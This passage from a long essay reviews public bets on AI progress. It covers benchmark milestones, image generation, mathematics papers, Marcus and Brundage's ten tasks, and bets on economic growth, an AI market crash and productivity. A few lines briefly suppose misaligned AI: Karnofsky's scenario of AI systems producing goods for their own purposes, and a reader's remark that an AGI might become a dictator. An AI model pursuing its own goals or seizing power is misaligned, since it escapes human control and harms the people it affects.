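She may not even know which side of the bet to take. Governments might pass a moratorium only after a frightening accident, when the chance of survival has already fallen. If she wants to spend her winnings on safety work, the money could be most useful after a proposal narrowly fails. And if good policy led to safe AI that made everyone rich, she might have little use for the money.

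Others would rather bet on smaller harms. One person offered to bet that deaths caused by AI would exceed 0.001 per 100,000 people by 2050, or about 80 deaths in a world of eight billion people. A few accidents involving self-driving vehicles could decide the bet, so the outcome would be almost no evidence about extinction.

### Whether writing terms is a skill

Some experienced forecasters blame bad terms on a lack of practice. One, while trying to arrange bets on another person's predictions for 2026, said that writing precise terms is a skill and that most people are not very good at it.

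One of the predictions was that a reputable institution would say AI had added at least 0.5% to US or world output. The forecaster quickly found that this had happened years before the author predicted it. A 2019 article cited an estimate by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers that AI had added $2 trillion in 2018, or more than 2% of world output. Another prediction was that companies would be selling humanoid household robots. As written, a useless robot that somebody bought as a novelty would have counted. The author replied that more than 80% of the questions on sites such as Metaculus were just as vague. But the forecaster, who had spent a great deal of time on Metaculus, thought its questions were a model of good practice.

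Practice helps with wording. Christiano's rulings settled the arguments over the Olympiad bet before the contest took place, and he accepted the result even though he lost. But in five months he and Yudkowsky, both experienced forecasters with knowledgeable people helping them, found only one disagreement that they could write down and settle within four years.

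## Bets on what AI systems can do

Christiano and Yudkowsky wanted a bet that would test a whole theory of how AI develops. Others have bet only on whether AI will be able to do specific tasks by a certain date. In each of these bets, the sceptic doubted that AI would advance as fast as the other side expected.

| Sceptic | Opponent | Stakes (sceptic : opponent) | Sceptic's break-even probability | Deadline | Outcome |
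|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and Besiroglu | Tomás B. | $500 : $500 | 50% | January 2026 | Sceptics conceded in March and December 2023 |
| Barnett and Besiroglu | Nathan Helm-Burger | $500 : $1,500 | 25% | January 2030 | Sceptics conceded in March and December 2023 |
| Vitor | Scott Alexander | $100 : $100 | 50% | June 2025 | Alexander won at the deadline |
| Daniel Litt | Besiroglu | $750 : $250 | 75% | March 2030 | Litt conceded in August 2026 |
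| Gary Marcus | Miles Brundage | $2,000 : $20,000 | 9% | End of 2027 | Open |

### Seven milestones

In April 2022 a LessWrong post put the chance that dangerous AI was only three to seven years away at more than 30%. It urged the leaders of effective altruism to pull the "fire alarm". Barnett, who made the exam bet with Caplan the following year, and Tamay Besiroglu, another AI researcher, thought the claim was greatly exaggerated. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, they offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one of these things would happen:

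- AI scores above 80% on every subject in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam.
- AI scores above 90% on MATH, a set of school competition problems, without a calculator.
- AI solves more than 80% of the competition problems in APPS, a programming test, at the first attempt.
- AI wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.
- A laboratory trains a single model with more than 10³⁰ calculations or $1 billion worth of computing.
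- A robot loads and unloads an ordinary dishwasher at nearly human speed without breaking anything.
- Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

Opponents could bet at even odds on what would happen by January 1, 2026, or give Barnett and Besiroglu 3:1 odds on what would happen by January 1, 2030. A user called Tomás B. took the 2026 bet. Nathan Helm-Burger took the 2030 bet, risking $1,500 to win $500.

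One critic pointed out that someone who believed the post's 30% estimate had no reason to accept the 2030 bet, because it required a 75% chance of at least two milestones. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so such a person should think them much more likely than 30%. But even if two milestones were certain to happen if the post was right, a believer would also have to think them 64% likely if it was wrong, since 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.64 = 0.75. For the even bet, they would need to be only 29% likely in that case. The critic was therefore right about the 2030 bet. The even bet was a fairer challenge, although the post had allowed until 2029 for the danger to arrive.

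Barnett told critics who wanted different terms that good bets on AI timelines are very hard to devise, and he invited them to try. Another critic complained about the return. Helm-Burger could make 33% on his stake over almost eight years, or less than 4% a year, which an index fund would probably beat.

Months later, a reader wondered whether the small number of takers showed that people on LessWrong didn't really believe in short timelines. This is Caplan's inference from silence, and it was a poor one here because Barnett and Besiroglu had offered $1,000 in total, which the two takers had used up. Several other people had said they were willing to bet, and at least one complained of arriving too late.

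The bet was also harder for the sceptics to win than it appears from their list. If the seven milestones were independent and each had a 25% chance of happening by 2026, the chance of at most one happening would be 44%, so a sceptic could think each milestone unlikely and still expect to lose. The milestones were not really independent, since the same advances in AI would bring several of them closer, which improved the sceptics' chances somewhat.

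### Conceding with years to go

Barnett thought from the start that he would probably lose the 2030 bet, but he took it because he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even. Within three months, Google's Minerva model scored just over 50% on MATH, where the previous best was 6.9%. Barnett lowered his estimate of his chances to about 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet, which were his break-even points.

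He downloaded the MATH problems only then. He had relied on other people's descriptions of them as difficult, but now found that many needed little more than plugging numbers into a formula. The 6.9% figure had also come from a version of GPT-2, a small and already outdated model.

In a retrospective that November, Barnett found fault with almost every milestone on the list. Random guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so 80% was a less demanding target than it sounded. The computing used to train the largest models had been doubling every six months, and if that continued, somebody would cross his threshold before 2026. Many human drivers cover far more than 100,000 miles in a lifetime. He still stood by his doubts about the dishwasher robot. He was "quite shocked" by his own reasoning and surprised that more people had not rushed to bet against him. On the play-money Manifold market *Will Matthew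 and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, he said he would likely lose because his timelines had been too long and he had not thought carefully about the milestones.

Barnett conceded on March 16, 2023, the week that OpenAI released GPT-4, although no milestone had clearly been reached. GPT-4 averaged 86% on MMLU, but the terms required more than 80% in every subject, and Barnett did not know whether it had met that threshold. He was tired of the prospect of people spending years declaring victory early. Besiroglu conceded on December 23, and both men paid. They would have lost the 2026 bet anyway, because by the summer of 2025 AI had passed 90% on MATH and won an Olympiad gold medal.

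One reader argued that Barnett should now accept the post's short timelines, since he had offered the bet as a test of them. Barnett said that depended on what people meant by AGI. Over two years, his median date for AI that does very well on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025. His median date for AI that radically transforms human life had moved from about 2070 to 2047. It was still later than the first date because he expected regulation, wars and other obstacles to slow things down.

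Barnett had said much the same before he started losing, which suggests it wasn't just an excuse. When he announced the two takers, he wrote that there was a huge gap between doing well on benchmarks (standard tests for AI) and having a large effect on the economy. He had chosen benchmarks because he thought people who expected a sudden takeoff and people who expected a gradual one could both accept them.

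### Five pictures

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made his bet in June 2022, just after OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E 2. The program could draw the objects he asked for but often combined them wrongly. When he asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander expected a few months of research to solve such problems. A reader called Vitor thought this was naive. Vitor believed the program had no internal model of the world and that truly solving the problem was "AI-complete", meaning it would take AI with general, human-like intelligence.

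Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms of Alexander's bet on image generators. On June 1, 2025, he and his opponent would give the best available generator five prompts, including one with a fox and one for a stained-glass library scene where a raven holding a key perches on a woman's shoulder. The generator would make ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win $100 if, for at least three prompts, at least one of the ten pictures was right in every detail. If the two disagreed, Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, would judge.

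Three months later, Alexander announced that he had won, because he thought Google's Imagen had got three of the prompts right. His readers objected, and Edwin Chen, who runs the data-labelling company Surge, asked his professional staff to grade the pictures. They accepted only one. Among the flaws was the bell on the llama's tail, which looked more like a globe. Alexander withdrew the claim and agreed to wait.

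In January 2024 Chen's team tested DALL-E 3 and accepted its pictures for two of the five prompts. Forecasters had put the chance of a win by the end of 2023 at 62%, and some of them were furious. By late 2024 Alexander had scored Google's Imagen 3 at three out of five, while *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* found only the stained-glass picture wrong. On the day of the deadline, ChatGPT's 4o model got all five right on the first attempt. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, though he had to attribute the basketball's doubtful shade of red to the picture's yellow tint.

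Vitor conceded but complained about Alexander's behaviour. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390*, Alexander had slightly changed the terms to suit the models' limitations, declared victory, retracted it, apologised and declared victory again, all without consulting Vitor. Alexander accepted the criticism and apologised. His original claim of victory had also ignored the terms, which concerned what AI could do on June 1, 2025. Success in 2022 would have been a good reason to concede early, but only Vitor could have made that decision.

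Vitor had claimed that the problem was unsolvable without something like general intelligence, but the bet's test was much easier to pass than that claim implied. An Astral Codex Ten reader noted that Alexander needed only three correct pictures out of 50. If a program draws each picture correctly with probability q, it gets at least one of ten right with probability 1 − (1 − q)¹⁰. Alexander had an even chance of winning once that probability reached 50%, which happens when q is about 6.7%, or one picture in 15.

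4o did far better than that, but Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of current AI, called Alexander's article a straw man. He argued that it ignored harder tests he had proposed, and that developers might have trained their models on these well-known prompts. Alexander answered that 4o did equally well on new prompts of similar difficulty, though he had already admitted that it failed a more complicated one that combined the fox, the raven, the key and the basketball with a newspaper headline. The bet showed that Vitor was wrong about how hard these five pictures were, but it could not settle whether the program understood them, because Alexander thinks understanding is just matching deeper patterns and Marcus does not.

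### A paper for the *Annals of Mathematics*

Besiroglu had changed sides by March 2025, when he bet Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, that AI would progress quickly. Litt had been mocking claims about AI that he considered exaggerated. Besiroglu staked $250 and Litt $750, so Litt needed to be at least 75% sure of winning to expect to break even.

Besiroglu (2025) set out the terms of a bet in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*. He would win if, by March 2030, the best AI could write number theory papers as good as those the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, published in 2025. The AI would have to do the research by itself, with no detailed mathematical guidance, for at most $100,000 of computing per paper. Litt would be the judge.

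Litt commented that the bet was an imperfect proxy for the question they had been discussing, whether AI would outperform top mathematicians at research. The $100,000 was a rough estimate of what it costs to have a top mathematician write such a paper. AI would have to show that it could succeed repeatedly, though Litt would also accept one spectacular result, such as an unaided proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He could not say what should happen if AI wrote excellent papers in some parts of number theory but not in others. He promised to lean towards giving Besiroglu the win in unclear cases.

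By February 2026, Daniel Litt expected to lose his bet. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) quotes him as saying that he had misjudged even existing models, and that the error had shown more in the mood of his comments than in their content. On August 1, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had produced new results on ten open problems, and Litt conceded within days.

He told Be Giant, in *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, that AI had not yet met the bet's terms but would do so very soon. In 2025 he had thought the models must lack some abilities, because they had nearly all the knowledge in the literature but were not doing the excellent mathematics that a human with that knowledge would do. They acquired some of these abilities more easily than he had expected, and did not need others because their superhuman strengths compensated. The models' best work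 also covered only "a fairly small sliver" of what mathematicians do, whereas he had assumed that an AI able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. He would have liked to win the money, but thought losing was probably better for science.

Litt's concession is unusually good evidence of sincerity because he was judging the bet himself. He could have waited until 2030 and argued about what counts as guidance or as *Annals* quality. Caplan is also the judge of his exam bet, and he has not conceded it even though he admits his forecast was wrong.

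Events soon supported Litt's decision. Häggström (2026) reports in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that OpenAI announced 722 manuscripts in October, each solving a well-known open problem. One of them proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, a number theory problem. If the AI found that proof without guidance and for less than $100,000, Litt might well have had to pay by then anyway. The proof of the full hypothesis in November would have been a harder case, because a mathematician spent months guiding the AI.

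### Ten tasks for the end of 2027

The Marcus–Brundage bet is the only one of these in which the believer in fast progress gave long odds, as Caplan thinks confident people should. Miles Brundage worked on AI policy at OpenAI for six years before leaving in October 2024. That December, he and Marcus published *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, which lists ten tasks, most of which Marcus had proposed earlier as tests of AGI. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

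To break even, Brundage needs a 20,000 ÷ 22,000, or about 91%, chance of winning. Marcus needs only about 9%, and the announcement warns readers not to infer from the odds that he lacks confidence. In January 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave Brundage only a 17% chance on the question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. At that probability, his expected loss was about $16,000.

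However, both men have promised to donate the full amount whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the right to choose the charity. Suppose Brundage thinks a dollar given to Marcus's charity does a fraction v as much good as a dollar given to his own. He gains $2,000 × (1 − v) if he wins and gives up $20,000 × (1 − v) if he loses. The break-even probability is still 10/11, because (1 − v) cancels out. But if v is 0.8, he is in effect risking $4,000 to gain $400. If he thinks the two charities are equally good, only his reputation is at stake.

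A panel of judges that Marcus and Brundage both accept will decide the outcome. The judges will ask whether each task is feasible at a modest cost, for instance $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, so AI doesn't fail a task merely because nobody has tried it. The tasks also must not require ten completely separate systems. The two men left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen.

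In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, published in September 2026, Marcus wrote that the number of tasks AI had solved was "approximately zero". That claim is hard to reconcile with the evidence on several of the tasks, especially since the terms require only feasibility. The judges have not ruled yet, so the table below is a rough assessment.

| Task | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, explain its plot and know when to laugh | Probably feasible for plot, less clear for humour |
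| Answer questions about new novels, including what they imply | Probably feasible |
| Write engaging obituaries of *New York Times* quality without inventing facts | Probably feasible with automated fact-checking, but open to dispute |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | Unclear |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Probably feasible with automated checking of citations |
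| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Close, depending on how strictly the judges read "reliably" and "bug-free" |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human help | Not shown |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human help | Not shown |
| Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries with little or no human help | Disputed, with strong candidates in mathematics |
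| Convert published proofs into a form that software can check | Very probably feasible |

The evidence is strongest for the last task, which Marcus and Brundage made easier after Litt raised concerns about how they had set it. AI now has to convert 20 papers out of 20, but only papers that rely on mathematics already in the software's libraries, or that a limited amount of further reading can connect to them. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof came with 17.4 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Turning an ordinary paper into Lean is a different job, because the AI must work out what a human author left unsaid, but it is hard to believe that AI could produce the Riemann proof in Lean and be unable to convert ordinary papers.

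Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* finds that AI can complete very large software projects when the results are easy to check. However, its main measure is the length of the tasks that AI completes half the time, which is not often enough to count as "reliably". A person who isn't a programmer may also describe a program too vaguely for anyone to check it easily.

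The film task is less clear. A reader of Astral Codex Ten pointed out in 2025 that YouTube already had a button for asking an AI about any video. Another replied that a fair test would need an unpublished script, because people discuss popular shows at length online and a model could repeat what they wrote. The terms require a film the AI has not seen and forbid it to read reviews, which deals with that problem.

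Marcus still considers making things up a basic failing of AI, and made-up facts would ruin an obituary or a legal brief. But the bet allows a large budget for each task, which a developer could spend on checking every name and citation against a database. The judges will have to decide how many errors to tolerate.

Brundage loses if AI fails more than two of the tasks. Even if AI can do the other seven, he still needs the judges to accept a Pulitzer-calibre book, an Oscar-calibre screenplay or a Nobel-calibre discovery. There is little sign of the first two. In the middle of the year, *Hurtling through 2026* checked a related prediction that AI could turn a one-paragraph prompt into a ten-hour text game as good as an admired existing one, and judged that it clearly had not come true. This is weak evidence about novels, but it suggests that long creative works remain difficult for AI.

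The Riemann proof is an obvious candidate for the remaining item, discoveries, but Marcus argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* that it depended on extensive guidance from Alpöge over several months. His objection is fair, because the terms require "little or no human involvement". He calls the result amazing but notes that the proof runs to 250,000 pages and that nobody has yet drawn general lessons from it. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts may be a better candidate, if the judges accept mathematics as science and find at least one of the results paradigm-shifting.

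If they accept only one of the three hardest tasks, Brundage must win all seven others. If the results are independent, even a 95% chance on each gives him only a 70% chance of winning all seven, well below the 91% he needed when he made the bet. He has a year left, and AI is improving quickly, but the odds he gave still look too generous.

### Why the sceptics lost early

Every sceptic whose bet has ended has lost, most of them years before the deadline. The Olympiad bet went the same way. Part of this pattern comes from how the bets work, so it is weaker evidence that sceptics are bad forecasters than it looks. A bet that AI will do something by a certain date can end early only if AI does it, or looks certain to, so a sceptic who is right has to wait until the deadline. Suppose people make 100 fair bets of this kind with a five-year limit. After two years, the believers will have won every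 bet that is over, and the 50 or so that the sceptics are going to win will all still be open. Marcus cannot win before the end of 2027. The software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor must wait even longer, because he bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass a demanding test of human-like conversation by 2029.

Believers in fast progress have also made predictions that failed to come true on time, and *2025 in AI predictions* lists several. The programmer Victor Taelin said he would bet up to $100,000 that AGI would exist by the end of 2025, defining it as AI that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as he could. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. AI solved one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, less than 11 months after his deadline, but with a different model and a good deal of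 human help. On the other side, Marcus had forecast that no single system would solve more than four of his ten tasks by the end of 2025.

A fairer comparison scores forecasts for the same period, whether or not they came true early. Todd (2026) did this for 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, and found that most groups had underestimated progress, as in the bets. Experienced forecasters and the public had underestimated it by a lot, and AI experts somewhat less. Only the leaders of AI companies had been too optimistic, and only slightly. In 2025 Todd had been accused of believing the companies' hype, but he concluded that his own forecasts had been too cautious.

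The sceptics have admitted that they lost partly because they chose easier tests than they realised. But judging how hard a test will be for AI is a large part of forecasting AI, so this does not excuse their mistake. Barnett could have read the MATH problems and extended the trend in computing before he bet. Litt knew his subject as well as almost anyone and still misjudged which parts of it AI needed to master. His error resembles Christiano's guess about the Olympiad, which Christiano attributed to people's tendency to overrate how hard their own field is.

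The same admission helps the sceptics in another way, because an easy test is weaker evidence on the larger question. One trader on Besiroglu's market calculated that the *Annals* publishes about 40 papers a year, so AI that could write them for $100,000 each could match the journal's annual output for $4 million. For $400 million it could produce 100 times as much, which he thought would be worth more than all the mathematical research that humans do in a year. He concluded that Litt could lose only if AI was already improving itself explosively. Litt instead conceded because of models that were brilliant at a narrow range of problems.

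These results also do not show that AI is dangerous. Marcus and Brundage say that their bet has nothing to do with whether they want AGI. Both worry about AI advancing too quickly, though they disagree about how quickly it is advancing. Barnett moved his dates forward without accepting the post's call for an emergency response.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that people had named the Riemann Hypothesis more often than any other problem as the one whose solution would be a warning of dangerously advanced AI. Yudkowsky compares the proof to a company announcing that it has made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is too weak for a bomb but shows that the process works. He reasons that the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can test, including improving AI. That may be right, but a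 correct proof doesn't establish that the methods will lead there, or that people would be unable to control the result.

Missed milestones would be equally poor evidence that AI is safe. When Barnett and Besiroglu published their list of milestones, one reader objected that an AGI "might become a dictator in every country on earth" and still be unable to wash the dishes.

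## Bets on economic growth, jobs and an AI crash

Barnett lost his bet on benchmarks but still expected AI to take decades to transform human life. Benchmark scores can rise a lot before the economy changes much, so some bettors have turned to official statistics on output, jobs and productivity. These figures are closer to what people care about, and neither bettor produces them.

The writer Freddie deBoer gave similar reasons when he offered a bet on the American economy in February 2026. Kling's *AI and the Economy* quotes his complaint that terms like AGI have no scientific definition and "let people move the goalposts endlessly". Unemployment and wages have standard definitions, and deBoer argued that if AI is about to revolutionise everything, the effect should be obvious in these figures.

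But a recession, a war or a pandemic can move the same figures, so bettors have to write terms that exclude these causes or accept that one of them may decide the bet.

### Growth of 15% in a year

On August 14, 2026, the economist Benjamin Moll used the social network X to propose a bet about explosive economic growth. Within two days, five people had agreed on terms. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, bet that US real GDP per capita (inflation-adjusted output per person) would rise by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. Tom Cohen and the AI researcher Samuel Albanie joined him, while Moll and Andrew Ho bet against it. Total US output last grew this fast during the Second World War.

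The fast-growth side staked $60,000 against $240,000, so it breaks even if it has a 20% chance of winning, while the other side needs an 80% chance. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), these stakes combine three separate bets, each at 4:1. MacAskill risks $10,000 against $40,000 from Moll, and Albanie and Cohen each risk $25,000 against $100,000 from Ho.

The fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter Q up to the end of 2033,

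GDP per capita in Q ≥ 1.15 × the highest GDP per capita in any quarter up to Q − 4

The comparison is with the previous peak because output can grow very quickly as an economy recovers from a slump. Suppose an index of GDP per capita peaks at 100 in early 2028, falls to 86 in a recession that summer, and then recovers and takes off:

| Quarter | Index | A year earlier | Rise over the year | Highest up to a year earlier | Rise above that peak |
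|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 Q3 | 102.0 | 86.0 | 18.6% | 100.0 | 2.0% |
| 2030 Q3 | 117.5 | 102.0 | 15.2% | 102.0 | 15.2% |
| 2030 Q4 | 121.0 | 104.0 | 16.3% | 104.0 | 16.3% |

A simple year-on-year rule would have given MacAskill's side the win in 2029, when people were only 2% better off than before the recession. Under the actual rule, the first quarter that might count is the third quarter of 2030, when the first figure is a rise of 15.2%. If the first figure is between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bettors wait for the government's third estimate. Suppose that estimate lowers the index to 117.2, a rise of 14.9%. The bet then stays open until the next quarter, when a first figure of 16.3% settles it immediately, and later revisions cannot reopen it.

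The Bureau of Labor Statistics recently revised a related figure by the same 0.3 percentage points. It first estimated that productivity grew 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026 (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, 2026), then raised the estimate to 2.4% within weeks (*Productivity and Costs*, 2026).

Moll posted the clause about the previous peak, which protects his side. MacAskill posted a clause that counts only human beings as population. It protects him if statisticians ever count AI systems as people, because output per head could then fall while total output soared. The bettors also agreed to adjust the stakes for inflation and to find a neutral arbiter if the government abandons the data series. They rely on each other's honour for payment.

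These clauses close most of the obvious loopholes, but the rule can still give odd results. Moll and Ho would win if GDP per capita grew by 14% a year for seven years, even though Americans would then be two and a half times as rich. If a disaster killed a tenth of the population while output rose by 4%, MacAskill's side would win, because output per survivor would rise by almost 16%.

The 20% figure also assumes that money is equally useful whoever wins. If growth is explosive, Cohen may already be much richer when Ho pays him. If an extra dollar is then worth half as much to him, his $100,000 counts as only $50,000, and he needs a 33% chance of winning to break even. If the boom comes because AI has taken jobs like his, an extra dollar is worth more to him, and he needs less than a 20% chance. MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks, but only after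 explosive growth had begun, when the money might come too late to help.

Tabarrok, who called a bet a tax on bullshit, writes in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) that he thinks neither side is bullshitting and that he would side with Moll. Ho has $200,000 at stake, so the usual complaint that public bets are too small to mean anything is hard to make here.

### World output quadrupled or halved

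Caplan made a bet on growth, with a much later deadline, against Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Caplan writes in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* that Karnofsky expects AI to change the world economy dramatically but can't say whether the change will be good or bad. Caplan expects AI to be like electricity or the internet, which took decades to have their full effect.

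Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in at least one year up to 2044, world output is either at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Karnofsky breaks even if his chance of winning is 1,000 ÷ 6,000, or about 17%, and Caplan breaks even if his is about 83%.

Output would have to grow by about 7.2% a year to quadruple in 20 years. At 3% a year, roughly the present rate, it would reach only 1.8 times its 2024 level by 2044. If growth stayed at 3% until 2034, it would then have to average 11.5% a year for ten years. Karnofsky believes he would have lost this bet in every previous 20-year period.

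Official statistics might miss some of the output that Karnofsky has in mind. His example is a world in which AI systems that don't share human goals produce huge quantities of goods for their own purposes, without enriching or attacking anyone. Caplan, who will judge the bet, has promised to count such production even if no government does. Karnofsky wins if Caplan finds it "plausible" that output crossed either threshold. This standard favours Karnofsky in doubtful cases, but the bet loses much of the advantage of using official statistics, because someone has to estimate the unmeasured output.

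Covering both directions lets Karnofsky bet on his belief that the world will become extremely strange, but it also means that the result alone won't show whether he was right to worry. The terms do not mention causes, so he would win if a nuclear war unrelated to AI halved world output. If AI caused human extinction, he would be right but, like Yudkowsky and Colbourn, could not collect.

### A crash measured by revenue

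In 2025 Remmelt Ellen staked $5,000 against Marcus Abramovitch's $25,000 that the AI market would crash by the end of 2026, which gave Ellen a break-even probability of 17%. Neither expected AI to advance as fast as the most dramatic forecasts predicted, but Ellen thought AI companies were spending far more on data centres than their products could earn.

They set out the terms in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*. Ellen would win if at least two of three revenue figures fell below a threshold, and none of them came close:

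| Measure | Threshold for a crash | Actual figures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's yearly revenue | Below $1.6 billion in 2025 or 2026 | About $13 billion in 2025, and an annual rate of $25 billion in February 2026 |
| Anthropic's yearly revenue | Below $400 million in 2025 or 2026 | Annual rate of $1 billion in January 2025 and $14 billion in February 2026 |
| Nvidia's data centre revenue | Below $8.5 billion in any quarter to the end of 2026 | About $51 billion in the quarter to October 2025 |

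A reader of the announcement gathered the OpenAI and Anthropic figures from press reports and the companies' own posts. Nvidia's figure comes from its quarterly results. At its February rate, Anthropic would have passed its yearly threshold in less than two weeks.

Ellen had effectively lost by early 2026. The same reader pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had both already earned more that year than their thresholds, so Ellen could no longer meet two of the three conditions, whatever happened to Nvidia. Abramovitch agreed and asked Ellen to pay.

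Ellen had begun to doubt his chances long before. He lowered his estimate first to about 25%, which still gave him an expected gain of $2,500, and then to 12.5%, which meant an expected loss of $1,250. He said he would stick to the bet. Abramovitch, an experienced trader, gave Ellen only a 4% chance and so expected to make $3,800.

The terms were also a poor match for Ellen's theory. He thought a crash was likely by 2029, three years after the bet's deadline, and that investment would probably fall while subscriptions mostly held up. When a reader asked how that could cause the large fall in revenue that the bet required, Ellen replied that revenue was a compromise. He had first proposed measures of investment, such as a steep fall in the number of AI funding deals, but Abramovitch didn't want to lose because of interest rates or tariffs. They also considered Anthropic's valuation, but Ellen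 worried that its executives would refuse to sell shares at a lower price until they had no choice. He had also asked for long odds, and he accepted a harder test in return.

Abramovitch clearly won, but the result is weak evidence against Ellen's argument about spending. Ellen observed that OpenAI and Anthropic were losing money on the products they sold. Companies can keep growing at a loss for as long as investors fund them, and the bet did not measure how long that would be.

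Ellen had another reason to accept poor odds. He planned to use any winnings to pay someone to organise communities against AI companies weakened by a crash, so a dollar would have been worth more to him then, much as it would have been to Dana, the builder, in a recession.

### An offer to Scott Alexander

DeBoer addressed his February 2026 offer to Scott Alexander, who had helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years. He offered to bet $5,000 that the American economy would still be basically "normal" on February 14, 2029. Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* lists his 17 conditions, all of which have to hold for him to win. They include:

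- Unemployment is no higher than 18%.
- Output is no more than 30% below or 35% above its February 2026 level, after inflation.
- Output per hour worked has not grown by more than 8% in any year or 20% over the three years.
- Employment in professional and business services has not fallen by more than 35%.
- No occupational category in the official statistics has lost half its jobs.

Alexander declined the three-year bet. His median date for AGI was in the early 2030s, and he thought it might take a few more years to have such large effects. *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* (2026) quotes his counteroffer: "If you want to make the same bet for 2036, I'm game."

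DeBoer took this as a retreat from an extravagant claim to a safer one, according to TBPN's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026). The two had not agreed on a bet by February 18. DeBoer's complaint is fair about some people, but not about Alexander. That same week, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, had predicted that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months, and a three-year bet would have tested that claim well. Alexander's dates were later, and he had offered to bet on them. Since deBoer also doubts that AI will ever fundamentally remake human life, the 2036 bet would have tested his view better than the one he proposed.

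Many readers thought his conditions were absurdly generous to him. The economy could grow by 10% a year for three years, or unemployment could reach 17%, without exceeding his limits. DeBoer answered, in a comment on Kling's post, that unemployment had reached about 15% during the pandemic for reasons unrelated to AI. He had found it hard to choose thresholds that an AI revolution would cross but an ordinary catastrophe would not.

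The condition on occupations has the opposite fault, because government statisticians track hundreds of narrow occupations and one of them could shrink by half with few people outside it noticing. Kling called the condition rash for this reason, and a trader named interpreters and translators as an obvious risk. Traders on a separate Manifold market gave the condition a 71% chance of holding, while a commenter there put most of the other conditions at around 90%.

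If the 17 conditions were independent, those figures would give deBoer only a 13% chance of meeting them all. The market on all 17 being met stood at 61% in February, and Kling's estimate was about 60%. The conditions are far from independent, because an event that broke one, such as a huge AI boom or a depression, would probably break several. But Kling also expected many or all of the benchmarks to be broken within six to eight years, so he could think deBoer likely to win the bet but wrong about AI.

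A smaller jobs bet could also be won for reasons other than AI. Under the announcement of Ellen's bet, Vasco Grilo, who had bet Colbourn that AI would not kill everyone, offered to bet against high unemployment. David Manheim agreed to stake $1,000 against $2,000 that the US rate would average more than 8% in 2027, so his break-even probability was one in three. Manheim's reasons included pessimism about American economic policy as well as AI, and a bad recession alone could win him the bet.

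### The productivity bet

Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford and Robert Gordon of Northwestern made a more modest bet, staking $400 on whether US productivity would grow by more than 1.8% a year on average between the first quarter of 2020 and the last quarter of 2029. Productivity here means output per hour worked in private businesses outside farming. Brynjolfsson bet on faster growth, partly because he thought AI would affect almost every industry. Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025) reports that Gordon expects some benefit from AI, but nothing comparable to replacing horses with trucks.

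Brynjolfsson is well ahead. Productivity grew by 2.3% a year from the end of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Growth would have to drop to about 0.8% a year for the rest of the decade to bring the decade's average down to 1.8%. Even if growth slowed to 1.5%, its average over the business cycle before the pandemic, the decade's average would be about 2%. In August 2026, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year* gave Brynjolfsson a 66% chance of winning. That looks too low, though only 14 people had made forecasts.

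The threshold was less ambitious than it seemed. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, written by a friend and business partner of Brynjolfsson's, cites Gordon's figure of 1.1% a year for productivity growth in the 2010s, which meant the rate had to rise by more than 60%. The economist Chad Syverson, writing for the think tank EIG in August 2026, put growth in the 2010s at about 1.5%, so the rate had to rise by only about 20%.

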